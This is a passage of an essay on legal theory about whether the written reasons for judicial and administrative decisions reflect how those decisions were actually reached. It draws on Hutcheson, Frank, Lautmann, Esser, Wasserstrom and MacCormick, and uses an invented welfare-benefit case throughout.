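# Whether the written justification of a decision reflects how it was actually reached, and what this means for automated decisions

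## What it means to reach a decision and what it means to justify one

Judges and officials usually have to explain their decisions in writing, a court in a published judgment and a tax or welfare office in a letter. For about a century, lawyers and philosophers have argued over how such texts relate to the thinking that came before them. The argument now extends to scoring systems and language models, which are used in decisions about people and come with their own explanations. Much of the argument depends on a few distinctions, which an invented case helps to keep clear.

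An official in a welfare office interviews a man who has applied for a housing benefit. He hesitates, corrects a date, and looks away when she asks about his savings. By the time he leaves, she has decided to refuse his application. When she opens his file to write the letter, she notices that he never sent in a bank statement, which every applicant must supply. Her letter gives the missing statement as the reason for the refusal and does not mention the interview. The office's rules do not allow her to refuse an application because the applicant made a bad impression, but they do allow her to refuse an incomplete one, so the refusal is lawful and would survive an appeal.

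### Production, representation and kinds of reason

The *production* of a decision is everything that led to the outcome, whether or not anyone stated it. Here it includes the man's hesitations and the official's impression of him, and perhaps also the late hour and an earlier applicant who had lied to her. The *representation* of the decision is the account she gives others, especially the letter. German legal writers call the two *Herstellung* and *Darstellung*. Luhmann (1966) applied this distinction to public administration in *Recht und Automation in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*.

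Kischel (2003), in *Die Begründung* ("The Statement of Reasons"), treats the decision itself (the operative part, in this case the refusal) as separate from the reasons given for it and from the process of reaching it. The refusal and the reasons are written down, so anyone can check them. The official reaches the refusal through a mental process, which can be conscious or unconscious, intellectual or emotional, and which seldom leaves a trace unless she takes notes.

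The word "reason" has a similar ambiguity. A *motivating reason* is a consideration that actually moved the decision-maker. A *justifying reason* is a consideration that supports the decision, whether or not it moved anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which calls justifying reasons "normative", gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, and if she acts for that reason, the same fact both justifies and motivates her decision. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The good reason still exists, but she did not act on it. The welfare official's case is similar, though the motive is less discreditable, since the missing bank statement justifies the refusal but the evasiveness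 motivated it.

The production of a decision includes more than motivating reasons. The Encyclopedia also recognises reasons that merely explain an action, and gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, while the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. In the benefit case, if tiredness at the late hour made the official harsher, it helped to produce the refusal, even though she never weighed it. She could honestly report all her motivating reasons and still leave out part of the production because she does not know about it.

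Two more terms describe what she did with the file. *Rationalisation* means finding reasons for an outcome after settling it on other grounds. A *pretext* is a stated reason that the decision-maker knows was not the real one. People often use the words interchangeably, but she can rationalise without using a pretext. She does so if, by the time she writes the letter the next morning, she sincerely thinks that the bank statement decided the matter. If she remembers that his manner decided it, she has done both.

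### Three questions about one letter

"That was not the real reason" is a common complaint about official letters, and it can mean several things. Suppose an official's letter gives a missing bank statement as the reason for a refusal. Someone may doubt that this is why she refused, which is a question about the letter as a report. Or they may doubt that a missing bank statement supports a refusal at all, or that she believed what she wrote. Small changes to the case can give these questions different answers.

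| What happened | Is the stated reason why she refused? | Does it support the refusal? | Did she believe it was her reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses because he seemed evasive, then finds the gap in the file and knowingly hides her motive behind it | No | Yes | No |
| The same, but when she writes she has persuaded herself that the gap decided the matter | No | Yes | Yes |
| She sees the gap first and refuses because of it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
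| She refuses because she thinks the statement is missing, but a colleague has misfiled it | Yes | No | Yes |
| She refuses because he seemed evasive and writes that the statement is missing, with the statement in front of her | No | No | No |

If the statement was misfiled, the official is in Othello's position. Her letter honestly and correctly reports what moved her, but nothing justifies the refusal. An official who uses a true fact as a pretext misleads the applicant only about what moved her. One who invents the gap also lies about the file, and a colleague with access to it could catch her.

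Each doubt calls for different evidence. Checking whether the reason supports the refusal requires the file and the rules. Whether she refused for that reason depends on how she reached the decision, and the file may contain no evidence of that. Her sincerity depends on what she knew about herself when she wrote the justification.

### Where "discovery" and "justification" come from

Much of the legal debate uses the terms *context of discovery* and *context of justification*, borrowed from the philosophy of science. Reichenbach (1938) introduced them in *Experience and Prediction*, where he sought to separate epistemology, the theory of knowledge, from psychology. He argued that actual thinking is vague, fluctuates and skips steps, so no theory can be logically complete and also follow what goes on in a thinker's head. Epistemology should instead work with a "rational reconstruction", an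 orderly set of steps that replaces the real ones between starting point and conclusion. He illustrated the two contexts with the difference between how a thinker finds a theorem and how he presents it to a public.

Karl Popper had already separated questions of fact from questions of validity in 1934, referring back to Kant, as Aufrecht (2018) notes in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*. But according to *Freedom in a Scientific Society* (2006), Reichenbach's text played a prominent part in making the distinction standard among philosophers of science. Richard Wasserstrom made it influential in legal theory in 1961, according to Silveira (2014) in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*.

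Philosophers today often reduce the contrast to two questions about a claim, how someone came to accept it and whether it is justified. Aufrecht argues that Reichenbach meant something else. On this reading, Reichenbach's reconstruction of a scientist's reasoning cuts the detours and fills in the missing links, but it has to keep any logical errors. Judging whether the reasoning holds is separate, and Reichenbach called it the critical task. A bad argument can therefore belong to the context of justification. Reichenbach's wording leaves some room for the more familiar reading too, since he also wrote that the philosopher chooses the steps of the reconstruction partly by considering whether they can be justified. Either way, "justification" had two senses from the start, an orderly account for others and the soundness of that account.

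Lawyers inherited two senses of "justification". Silveira defines it as how the judge publicly justifies a decision, but then sums up the contrast between reaching a decision and justifying it with a sentence from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, who asks a different question, whether there are good justifying reasons for the ruling. Neumann does something similar in *Wahrheit statt Autorität* ("Truth Instead of Authority"), where he glosses *Darstellung* (representation) with the German word for justification.

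The benefit case shows why the two need separate names. Suppose the man's income is also above the legal limit, but the official never noticed. His income is then a justifying reason for the refusal, even though the letter doesn't mention it. The official did cite the misfiled bank statement in the letter, but it doesn't justify the refusal. The representation is whatever explanation she gave, and one has to know what it contains before asking whether it justifies the refusal.

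Scholars disagree about what a statement of reasons should be. According to Kischel, it gives the grounds that the official believes led her to the decision. According to Neumann, the reasons in a judgment should show that the ruling is right, but they neither should nor can prove that the judge reached it from the right motives. The welfare official therefore wrote the wrong letter on Kischel's account but not on Neumann's, although Neumann would still allow one to criticise her for deciding as she did.

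### Silveira's six elements

Silveira thinks the debate over whether discovery and justification can be separated uses terms that are too coarse. He proposes dividing each into reasons, acts and processes. The scheme applies to the benefit case as follows.

| | Discovery | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | What leads her to refuse: he seemed evasive | The arguments for the refusal: the bank statement is missing, and the office may refuse incomplete applications |
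| Acts | The moment in which it strikes her that he is hiding something | Writing the letter |
| Processes | Questioning him, testing her suspicion against his answers, settling on a refusal | Going through the file and the rules for grounds that will support a refusal |

Silveira takes much of the discovery column from Bruce Anderson's 1996 book on legal decision-making, which describes deciding as a series of questions, insights and tests. This description allows more exact claims about irrationality. A sudden insight may be neither deliberate nor rational, but the process in which an official checks and orders her insights can be both. Evidence that judges have hunches is therefore not enough to show that they decide by hunch.

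The scheme also allows one column to influence the other. In Silveira's example, John's wife invites him to a party. He feels lazy and stays at home, but tells her that they should save the cost of a babysitter. The saving may be real, and John may have decided to stay at home only once he knew that he had this excuse. Similarly, the welfare official could have been inclined to refuse but unwilling to commit herself until she had found grounds in the file. In that case, the outcome was still open when she started looking, so her search was part of the decision's production and not "rationalisation" in the strict sense.

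Silveira also distinguishes personal justification, which a decider uses to convince herself, from interpersonal justification, which she offers to others. The man's manner convinced the official, but it could not have justified the decision to anyone else. The two kinds often overlap, because many people are satisfied with a decision only when they think they could defend it to someone else.

The scheme has two limits. First, Silveira includes biases and prejudices among the reasons of discovery, along with the law and desirable consequences. This makes the category wider than "motivating reason", because a prejudice can steer someone who never treats it as a consideration. Second, all six boxes classify what happened, which doesn't establish whether the arguments in the letter are good.

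On that point, Silveira argues that a ruling is not justified merely because it accords with the law, a view many lawyers would reject. He compares such a ruling to the belief of a person who tosses a coin and concludes that it is raining, who may be right but has no justification. In his longer example, also from Anderson, an arbiter had to decide which of two insurers should pay a woman injured while opening the boot of her own car. The answer depended on whether she counted as an "occupant", and the arbiter consulted the statutes, a dictionary, earlier cases and the law of other Canadian provinces before deciding that she did not. Silveira argues that this work makes the decision better justified, even if a guess would have given the same result, provided the arbiter lets readers see it. The example is persuasive about the value of care but less informative about motive, since the arbiter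 had no hidden one, so it leaves the welfare official's case open.

### What written reasons are for

*The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation?* (Hendrickx, 2024) starts from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's definition of reason-giving as "the explicit act of offering a justification or explanation for the result reached". The definition includes both justification and explanation, the two functions over which Kischel and Neumann differ. In most civil-law countries, judges have a statutory duty to give reasons. Neumann argues that a public authority in a democracy owes a justification to the people whose interests it affects. He considers the objection that a correct ruling does not need reasons, and that reasons for an incorrect one are at best flawed and at worst a façade. He replies that believers do not expect reasons from God at the Last Judgement, and that demanding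 them would be blasphemy, but a public authority does not have God's standing.

The welfare office's letter illustrates the more practical purposes of giving reasons. It tells the man that he lacks a bank statement, which helps him judge whether an appeal is worthwhile and gives the appeal body something to review. The reason also affects later cases. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) takes from Schauer the point that a reason is normally broader than the decision it supports, so if a missing bank statement is enough to refuse this man, it is enough to refuse the next applicant. Having to give reasons also disciplines the person who writes them. Someone who expects to explain herself is likely to work more slowly and avoid results she cannot defend, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues regard this restraint on human judgement as the main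 purpose of giving reasons. They add a purpose that has little to do with results, which is to show respect. A person who receives reasons can criticise them, even where no appeal is possible.

When the stated reasons are sound but are not the ones that moved the official, some of these purposes suffer more than others. The man can send in his bank statement, apply again and meet the same suspicion, without ever getting the chance to explain why he hesitated. An appeal body will confirm that the statement was missing without hearing about the interview. The letter works as guidance for later cases if the official refuses everyone who leaves out a bank statement, but it is misleading if she overlooks the omission in applicants she trusts. The disciplining effect may suffer least, because she could not have written "he seemed evasive" in the letter. If the file had been complete, she would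 have had to find another lawful ground or grant the benefit.

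## The pessimistic view that reasons cover a decision already made

The welfare official decided during the interview and found her reason in the file afterwards. Critics of the courts have long suspected that judges usually work the same way. On their account, a judge first decides who should win, on grounds that may have little to do with the law, and then looks for legal arguments to support that result. They conclude that published reasons generally conceal how a decision was reached. This is the *realist-pessimist critique*. Its supporters can cite judges' testimony, a sociologist's year inside two courts, and an argument about how much the law leaves open, though several of the writers they rely on were less pessimistic than they are.

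### Hutcheson's hunch

Hutcheson (1929), in *The Judgment Intuitive*, argued that good judges decide by hunch, drawing on his eleven years as a federal trial judge in Texas and eighteen years as a lawyer before that. His university had taught him to think of a judge as a "cold logic engine" that matched facts to precedents. As a very young lawyer, he heard a learned judge announce at the end of a difficult trial that, because modern prejudice prevented him from throwing dice, he would take the case away and wait for his hunch. Hutcheson thought at the time that this was a poor joke.

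The dice come from the French satirist Rabelais, whose Judge Bridlegoose studies the papers in a case at length and then rolls dice to pick the winner. He uses large dice for simple cases and small ones for complicated cases. Hutcheson says he does much the same without the dice. He decides plain cases "more or less offhand", by rule of thumb. In a hard case, he goes through all the material and broods over it until he has a hunch, "that intuitive flash of understanding" which connects the question with an answer.

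He gives examples from shipping and patent law. After a collision at sea, each crew swears that the other ship was at fault, and he had learned not to rely on how witnesses behave, because the cleverest liars often make the best impression. He therefore reconciled as much of the testimony as he could, then replayed the accident in his head with everyone where they said they had been, looking for gaps. He might do this many times before he had a hunch about how to rearrange the scene so that it worked. Such a hunch is a hypothesis about the facts, and the judge tests it before relying on it.

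In the patent case, one side claimed an invention of the highest order and the other saw only a mechanical improvement. Hutcheson told the lawyers that he would read everything and then give his mind a chance to "hunch it out". One lawyer was delighted and the other looked impatient. His hunch was that there was an invention and that the defendant had infringed the patent. He then wrote an opinion so full of legal language that it satisfied even the impatient lawyer, and both sides accepted the result.

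Someone who read that opinion would have learned nothing about the hunch. Hutcheson himself distinguishes the decision from the "apologia" in which the judge explains or excuses it. He agrees with the legal scholar Max Radin, who wrote in 1925 that a judge first feels that a certain result is desirable and then looks for a legal category that will produce it. According to Radin, the struggle is to state the reasons so that they pass muster. Hutcheson adds that a judge has to avoid looking arbitrary and feels uncomfortable until he finds a category that at least seems to support him. He had known judges whose rulings were sound, although higher courts hardly ever upheld them for the reasons the judges gave.

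He also thought that judges often could not say how they had reached a result, because once they had decided, the process could become "wholly lost to view". The welfare official, by contrast, could remember the interview if she tried. Such a judge may sincerely give reasons that misdescribe his own thinking, and a stricter duty of honesty would not make them more accurate.

Hutcheson saw no problem with this. He writes that judges do choose categories that will produce what they regard as a proper result, and that they should, because reasoning about practical matters achieves nothing without an impulse behind it. A lawyer follows only the hunches that help the client, but a judge has no client and can follow a hunch wherever it leads. Hutcheson wanted law schools to study and train this intuition. He trusted experienced judges and was defending their use of it, so his account is an accusation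 only for readers who trust judges less.

### Frank and the German free law movement

Jerome Frank, a practising lawyer who later became a federal appeal judge, adopted Hutcheson's account in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) but made it much less reassuring. Frank argued that people, including judges, ordinarily start from a conclusion and then look for premises that support it. He traced a judge's conclusion to the judge's whole personality, including likes and dislikes that no judge would put in writing. A witness's accent, cough or gesture could stir an old memory and affect how much of the testimony the judge heard, remembered or believed. Frank's account would also easily cover an official who turns against a man because the man looks away.

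Frank thought that lawyers resisted this picture because they wanted from the law the certainty that a child expects from its father. He advised judges to accept that this certainty was an illusion and to get to know their own prejudices. His critique is harsher than Hutcheson's because a hunch may be wiser than any argument the judge can find for it, while a judge could not defend a reaction to someone's accent at all.

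In Germany the attack on legal method had begun earlier, in 1906, when Hermann Kantorowicz published *Der Kampf um die Rechtswissenschaft* ("The Struggle for Legal Science") under the pseudonym Gnaeus Flavius. The pamphlet criticised the way jurists worked and recommended an exchange with sociology. Rüdiger Lautmann (2025), in *Die Idee des Sozialen im Denken des Rechts*, a history of relations between law and sociology, reports that jurists of the time cited it more than any other work. Max Weber invited Kantorowicz to speak at the founding congress of the German Sociological Association. The pamphlet became the manifesto of the free law movement, whose members held that statutes leave many gaps and that judges fill them with their own value judgments.

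Hermann Isay, a late member of the movement, gave the idea its fullest form in *Rechtsnorm und Entscheidung* ("Legal Norm and Decision"), published in the same year as Hutcheson's article. According to Röhl (2012), in *Beiträge von 2008 bis 2011*, a collection of his posts on the sociology of law, Isay held that judges find their decisions by intuition or a feeling for values, and only afterwards check them against a legal norm. Isay called the way judges find decisions irrational, though he did not mean arbitrary or dishonest, and he refused to leave the subject to psychologists. He thought that a person who feels the value of something grasps something that exists independently of anyone's state of mind, and he looked to Edmund Husserl's philosophy for a method of studying it.

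Critics of legal method often say that the arguments in a judgment only justify the result afterwards, or even hide the real motives. Röhl points out that neither Isay nor Luhmann, on whom such critics commonly rely, said this. Isay's judge checks the result against the law, and the result can fail that check. If the judge drops an intuition because no norm supports it, the law has influenced the outcome, even though it did not suggest that outcome.

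### A year inside two courts

One judge's account of his own decisions, with a theory built around it, can't establish how judges in general decide. According to Röhl's *Gegenstand und Methode der Rechtssoziologie*, lawyers ask how the judge should decide, while sociologists of law ask why judges decide as they do and whether the statute really motivates them.

To find out, Lautmann worked as a judge at two German courts for a year and observed his colleagues without telling them. He held the rank of *Gerichtsassessor*, which a qualified lawyer held at the start of a judicial career. He published the results in *Justiz, die stille Gewalt* (1972), roughly "The Judiciary, the Silent Power". Working undercover gave him access to work that outsiders do not see. According to Wrase, in *Recht und soziale Praxis*, the study covers informal conversations and deliberations as well as hearings, and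 would be hard to repeat in this form.

Lautmann found that a judge forms a first impression from items he selects from the file. Certain details serve as cues that give him an initial direction and often make him side with one party. According to Wrase's summary of the findings, the impression often lasts until the judgment because the judge then looks mainly for information that confirms it. Working habits, a professional self-image, everyday theories about how people behave and the need to save effort all contribute. New information can still change or reverse the impression in difficult or unusual cases, or where the evidence is thin.

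In civil cases, procedural law lets judges protect a first impression. The parties have to set out their claims in enough detail and prove what the other side disputes, and judges can apply these requirements strictly or generously. Suppose a builder sues a customer over an unpaid bill, and she replies that the work was defective. A judge who takes her for a bad payer can find her account of the defects too vague and order her to pay, while one who distrusts the builder can ask her for more detail or call an expert. The strict judge will write that the defendant did not describe the defects precisely enough. This is true and a proper legal ground, but it does not explain why he was strict with her.

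*Rechtsschutz durch Entscheidungsarchitekturen* (Schmees, 2024) quotes Lautmann's view that judges write a judgment to justify a ruling already agreed, not to publish their actual motives. This claim is about the text's purpose and does not require the judge to be dishonest. The parties and the appeal judges will want to know whether the law supports the ruling. A confession that the defendant looked like a bad payer would not help them decide that, and it would give her lawyer something to attack. Wrase notes that judges who want to protect a ruling against appeal also add considerations that did not guide them.

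The form of a judgment widens the gap between the written reasons and how the judge reached the decision. A judgment runs from a general rule through the facts to the result, whereas the judges in these studies started from the problem in the file and worked towards a rule that would fit it. But they had the later text in mind while they were choosing facts and rules, so the studies did not find separate stages of deciding and writing. Wrase reports that Peter Stegmaier's study of judges confirmed this in 2009. "Already made" is therefore too strong for many decisions, and those who think that writing constrains the judge start their argument here.

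### Results envisaged in advance

The German legal scholar Josef Esser offered a theory of what Lautmann was observing. The second edition of his *Vorverständnis und Methodenwahl in der Rechtsfindung* ("Preunderstanding and Choice of Method in Finding Law") also appeared in 1972. In Esser's view, lawyers already have an idea of the just solution to a case before they try to interpret the statute, and that idea comes from convictions formed over a lifetime.

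Röhl writes that the judge then asks whether the solution is plausible and whether others could agree to it, which Esser called a check for rightness. After that, the judge turns to the accepted methods of interpretation, such as reading the statute for its wording, its history or its purpose. These methods can give different results, and the judge picks the one that leads to the solution. The judge does this to show that the solution is compatible with the law, which Esser called a check for consistency. So the judge does not read the statute with an open mind. In a sentence that Schmees quotes, Esser writes that interpreters imagine possible results in advance and work out from them how the text can be understood.

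Esser thought that nobody can understand any text without prior expectations, so a judge who has them is not showing prejudice. He defended the rationality of judging against Isay, arguing that the judge keeps checking the result as soon as a potentially helpful norm comes into view. He later complained about readers who took him for a follower of the free law movement. In his view, lawyers need the traditional methods because these supply arguments that other lawyers can accept. The methods therefore do more than disguise a decision, although their role in persuading other lawyers is smaller than the one many textbooks give them.

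The legal scholar Matthias Jestaedt puts it more sharply. He writes that people who argue by legal method mostly do something other than what they say they do, and leave it unstated behind the method's façade. Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a public law scholar and former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, uses the same image for a milder claim. He accepts that people find it easier to live with a decision when it looks like the only correct one. But Schmees quotes him as saying that a façade that is impressive only from outside and hides the real procedure cannot be the model for a state under law.

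Hoffmann-Riem argues that written reasons usually leave out some of the factors that mattered. People must be able to follow official decisions and, where necessary, have them reviewed, which he thinks requires more openness about how officials reached them. He does not say that the stated reasons are false or that the hidden ones are shameful. A court might leave out its worry about the cost of a ruling, or a compromise between its members, and still give good reasons. His complaint also assumes that judges could disclose more than they do, but Hutcheson's judge could not, because he has forgotten how he reached his decision.

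### The argument from several permissible outcomes

The critique does not have to rest on confessions or on what one observer saw. It can also take the form of an argument:

1. In many cases the legal materials permit more than one outcome. These materials are the statutes, the precedents, the evidence and the accepted methods of interpretation.
2. The judge still reaches a single outcome, so something other than the legal materials selects it.
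3. The written reasons mention only the legal materials.
4. A reader therefore cannot recover from the reasons what selected the outcome.

Suppose that in the benefit case the rules ask for a "recent" bank statement and the man has sent one that is four months old. The official could refuse him because the statement does not show what he has now, or accept it because the rules set no limit and her colleagues have accepted older ones. She distrusts him, so she refuses, and her letter explains why a four-month-old statement is not recent. If she had liked him, she could have written an equally good note in favour of the benefit, and neither text would mention what she thought of him.

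The claim that the materials permit several outcomes is a legal one, which lawyers can test by trying to write an acceptable judgment for each side. It has respectable support. According to Lautmann, the same norm produces different results when lawyers handle it by different methods, and nobody can get a reliable answer from a statute without knowing how scholars and the highest courts have interpreted it. The Federal Constitutional Court has described interpretation as a discourse in which experts can doubt an answer even when the method is flawless. How many cases are open in this way is an empirical question, and a much harder one, because answering it requires a fair sample of cases and not only the famous ones.

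If the legal materials leave a question open, then by definition something else must select the outcome. But identifying it is again an empirical matter. Legal theory cannot establish whether a judge was moved by a sense of justice, dislike of the defendant or a wish to finish early.

The argument's claim about the content of written reasons is the easiest part to check, since anyone can read published judgments, and it needs correcting. According to the linguistic and rhetorical studies that Wrase cites, courts rarely argue closely from the text of norms and rely mainly on everyday arguments about the case, earlier decisions and commentaries. Written reasons therefore contain more than law in the strict sense. It would be more accurate to say that judges mention only what other lawyers will accept as a reason. Lautmann makes a compatible observation about legal scholarship, where scholars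 introduce considerations about society bashfully and without labelling them.

The most disputable step is the phrase "something other than the legal materials", which can mean either that the materials did not *compel* the result or that some factor outside them *caused* it. Suppose the official weighs the purpose of the rule against the practice of her colleagues and honestly finds the purpose more important. The rules did not force her to refuse, yet her letter can state exactly what persuaded her. The Constitutional Court describes judging in this way when it says that the better reasons should finally tip the balance. In its *Soraya* decision of 1973, it accepted that judging contains an element of will but insisted that the ruling must rest on rational argument. The argument from several permissible outcomes shows only that unstated factors could move a judge, and only evidence about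 judges can settle whether they do.

Another objection to the argument comes from Thomas Vesting, a legal theorist whom Schmees discusses. He argues that a judge works out the options while interpreting the rule, rather than choosing between several defensible solutions that already exist. If so, the selection is harder to locate, but it can still do harm. In the builder's case, the judge had already treated the complaint as vague by the time he reached the question of law, and he never chose between two finished judgments.

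The conclusion also applies only to a reader with a single text. Someone who collects a hundred letters from the same office might notice that officials call a four-month-old statement recent when the applicant has a job and out of date when he has none. A critic can therefore accept that a single judgment does not show what led to the outcome and still hope to discover it from many.

### What the court observations can support

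Lautmann's study is evidence about the selecting factor, but it is weak evidence about judges in general. One observer spent one year at two courts around 1970, and nobody else could check what he saw. Because he observed in secret, his colleagues did not perform for him, but they also could not correct his interpretation. He was also not neutral in the dispute between law and sociology. He now says that his writing on the two disciplines in those years could be called "activist", though he applies the word to his programme for legal scholarship and not to his observations in court.

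Later research supports some of Lautmann's findings. Wrase cites studies led by Schünemann in 1983 and Drosdeck in 1997 that also found that judges hold on to a first impression and look for information that fits it. Research on criminal trials suggests that the prosecution's version in the indictment gives judges strong expectations before the hearing begins, although careful judges form several hypotheses about what happened. This makes it unlikely that Lautmann just happened to study two unusual courts.

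However, these studies support only part of the critique. They show that judges form a view early and tend to keep it, but not that this view comes from something a judge would be ashamed to write down. An experienced judge may see within minutes that a claim is out of time, look for confirmation and find it. The written reason is then the real one, even though the judge formed the impression before searching for support.

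Röhl also argues that legal method alone cannot prove that it determines decisions, or rule outside influences in or out, so researchers need to observe judges. But most close studies of judges examine how they establish the facts, not how they derive a result from the law. The evidence is therefore stronger for Frank's and Lautmann's suspicion that judges believe one side too soon than for the claim that they distort their interpretation of statutes to suit a result.

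Interviews with judges give a less uniform picture. In *Recht als Verantwortungsinstanz*, Hellmig made a preliminary evaluation of such interviews and did not find a clear conflict between legal method and practice. The judges' views varied widely, and personal responsibility played a key part in how they described their decisions. A pessimist will reply that interviews are weak evidence because judges may believe the reasons they give. That is a fair point, but it applies equally to Hutcheson, whose confession was also a judge's report about himself. Experiments that change one detail in an otherwise identical file do not rely on such reports.

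### Easy cases

In many cases the law permits only one outcome, so the argument from several permissible outcomes does not apply. If a tenant has paid no rent for a year and offers no defence, the landlord will win before almost any judge, whatever the judge thinks of landlords. Hutcheson himself relied on hunches only in difficult cases and decided the rest by rule of thumb. Legal scholars easily underestimate how common such clear cases are, since they mostly read appeal judgments, and parties with hopeless claims seldom pay for an appeal.

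Easy cases also show that the timing of the reasons proves little. A judge may know the result after reading one page of the file and write the reasons a week later. The decision was already made, as the critique says, but the written reasons are the ones that led the judge to it. Describing reasons as written "after the event" often implies, without justification, that they are not the real ones. They are a rationalisation in the strict sense only if the decision was made on other grounds.

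The pessimist can still reply that a case may look easy because the judge has already believed one of the parties. Wrase quotes Stegmaier's description of the routine case, in which the judge identifies the relevant norm very quickly, classifies the claimant as reliable on the basis of experience, and expects the usual result. Experience with claimants of that type partly influences the decision, and the judgment may not mention it. This worry hardly arises in the tenant's case, where nobody disputes the facts, but it does arise wherever the result depends on whom to believe. At busy local courts, where judges have to keep up with a large caseload and concentrate on a few aspects of each dispute, nobody may ever discover that the case was more difficult than it looked.

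### Predictable judges

Scholars usually count Frank and Hutcheson among the American legal realists, who criticized legal formalism. Most of the realists did not think that judges decide by whim, although Frank's emphasis on personality made it easy to caricature them that way. Karl Llewellyn, perhaps the best known, doubted that rules control decisions as firmly as lawyers pretend, but according to Röhl he was convinced that lawyers' shared ways of thinking and acting matter far more than the individual judge's personality. The philosopher Brian Leiter has developed this into a general interpretation of the movement, in which the realists held that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case, in patterns that an observer can learn to predict.

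In 1928 Herman Oliphant, another realist, gave the example of two lines of old cases on promises not to compete. Courts had enforced the promises in one line and refused to in the other, and the rules in their opinions seemed to contradict each other. Oliphant found that courts generally enforced a business seller's promise not to compete with the buyer, but refused to enforce an employee's promise not to compete with a former employer. The judges were responding to a sensible difference between commercial situations, whatever doctrine they cited in their opinions.

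John Dickinson criticised Hutcheson along similar lines in 1931. According to Röhl, Dickinson argued that judges absorb the law's concepts during their training and career and feel bound by them, so statutes and precedents considerably affect their decisions. He left open how large this effect is compared with that of the judge's personality. On this view, a hunch that comes from thirty years of legal work is partly a product of the law. Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, likewise treats intuition as a skill that repeatedly leads good practitioners to the right path. In Hutcheson's patent case, this would mean that long practice had taught him to recognise an invention, much as a doctor may recognise an illness before being able to list the signs.

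German judges also have practical reasons to be predictable. Wrase reports that they try to decide similar cases the same way, and that where they find no suitable precedent, they often develop their own approach and keep to it. They follow their court's practice too, partly because senior judges assess them for promotion, so deciding cases by passing sympathies would hurt their careers.

These points count heavily against Frank's version of the critique, but less against the claim that written reasons conceal the real ones, because a hidden factor can affect decisions consistently. Oliphant's courts were predictable, yet a lawyer who relied on the rules in their opinions would have advised clients badly. If officials always doubt applicants without a job but never say so in their letters, their decisions are easy to predict even though the reason is hidden. That predictability helps a lawyer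 who has seen hundreds of cases much more than an applicant who receives one letter.

### Why the view is pessimistic as well as realist

Realists in this debate claim that legal rules do not fully explain what judges decide, and that judges often reach a result before they have the argument for it. Hutcheson, Isay and Esser all accept some version of this, and none of them thinks it discredits judgments. Pessimists add that judges often could not defend their unstated grounds in public, and that readers are generally misled about them.

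The pessimist also expects little from better legal training or longer judgments. If a skilled lawyer can write good reasons for either side, then more skill makes it easier to support whatever outcome the judge already prefers. Thorough reasons would show ability but little about motive. This argument assumes that judges hardly ever abandon a result because they cannot justify it. Isay's check against the norm gives reason to doubt that, as do Lautmann's judges, who thought about the later text while they were still deciding. Hoffmann-Riem does not go so far either, since he asks courts to disclose more, which would be pointless if disclosure could only produce a better façade.

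How people judge the practice also depends on what they want from the written opinion. Hutcheson wanted a just result and an opinion that later judges could follow, and he told the patent case as a happy story because it ended with both. A pessimist would point out that the losing side accepted its defeat because of an argument the judge had put together after deciding.

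## The view that only the soundness of the reasons matters

On the *soundness view*, people who ask a court for reasons want to know whether the law supports the ruling, not how the judge arrived at it. A gap between the production of a decision and its representation is then normal, and it does no harm as long as the stated reasons are good. A lawyer who holds this view can accept almost everything the pessimists have observed, including that Lautmann's judges settled on a winner early, and still find nothing wrong with written reasons. The legal philosophers Richard Wasserstrom, Neil MacCormick and Joseph Raz supplied the main arguments for the view. Luhmann reached a related position in a book about offices that were beginning to use computers.

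### A formula drawn from a hat

Wasserstrom's *The Judicial Decision* (1961) tried to reconcile the realists with the formalists, who described judging as deduction from legal rules. He argued that both could be right, because the realists had described discovery, the way a judge hits on a conclusion, and the formalists had described justification, the procedure by which a judge tests and supports that conclusion.

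Anderson (1992), in *"Discovery" in Judicial Decision-Making*, retells Wasserstrom's main example. A scientist announces a cancer vaccine and tells his colleagues that he found it by writing 1,000 chemical combinations on slips of paper, putting them in a big hat and pulling one out. This is an absurd way to look for a vaccine, but his colleagues still have to test the vaccine to learn whether it works. Similarly, a judge's mood or upbringing may explain why a ruling occurred to her, but a lawyer who wants to know whether the ruling is justified has to look at the arguments for it.

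Wasserstrom cared more about how judges reach their decisions than the hat example suggests. He thought that judges should test a conclusion before acting on it, and that the standards of justification also guide the search for a ruling. He regarded the published opinion as a report of that testing. On his account, an opinion would still be a false report if the judge ruled on a hunch she never tested and left a clerk to find the arguments.

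Anderson objects that Wasserstrom reconciled the formalists with a caricature of Frank. Frank had distinguished five activities: puzzling over a case, having a hunch, testing it, reaching a judgment and setting it out for others. He had written that a judge who cannot find proper arguments for a conclusion will drop it, unless he is "arbitrary or mad". Wasserstrom reduced the five activities to two processes and put the hunch in the one he considered less important. Wasserstrom did no research into how judges decide, and settled the dispute by sorting other people's claims into categories.

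The categories show that a judgment can be right even if it began as a hunch, but it doesn't follow that nobody needs to study hunches. Frank, who wanted judges to know their own prejudices, had a practical reason to study hunches. He wrote that the bigots and the dishonest men on the bench "would lose their disguises" if every opinion set out the actual grounds of the decision.

### MacCormick's test for rival rulings

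MacCormick adopted the distinction in *Legal Reasoning and Legal Theory* (1978). He wrote that what prompts a judge to favour one side is "quite a different matter" from whether good reasons justify that choice. According to Spaak, who reviewed one of his later books, MacCormick concentrated on English and Scottish court decisions and held that legal reasoning is ultimately about giving justifying reasons.

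He took the pessimists seriously enough to ask whether judges decide on other grounds and use these reasons only to hide that. His reply starts from what he calls first-order justification, in which the judge deduces the ruling from a legal rule and the proven facts. Two opposite rulings can be equally valid in this sense if they start from different rules. An official whose rule is that a bank statement is recent only if it is less than three months old will reject the four-month-old one. A colleague whose rule is that a statement is recent unless something suggests that the applicant's finances have changed will accept it.

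Second-order justification is supposed to choose between the two rules. The judge treats each as a rule for all similar cases, then asks whether it fits the rest of the law and what would happen if courts adopted it. MacCormick compared this with Popper's account of science, in which researchers test competing hypotheses against each other and reject those that fail. If these tests always left only one rule, a judge who followed a private motive to the wrong result would have to make a mistake that a careful reader could find.

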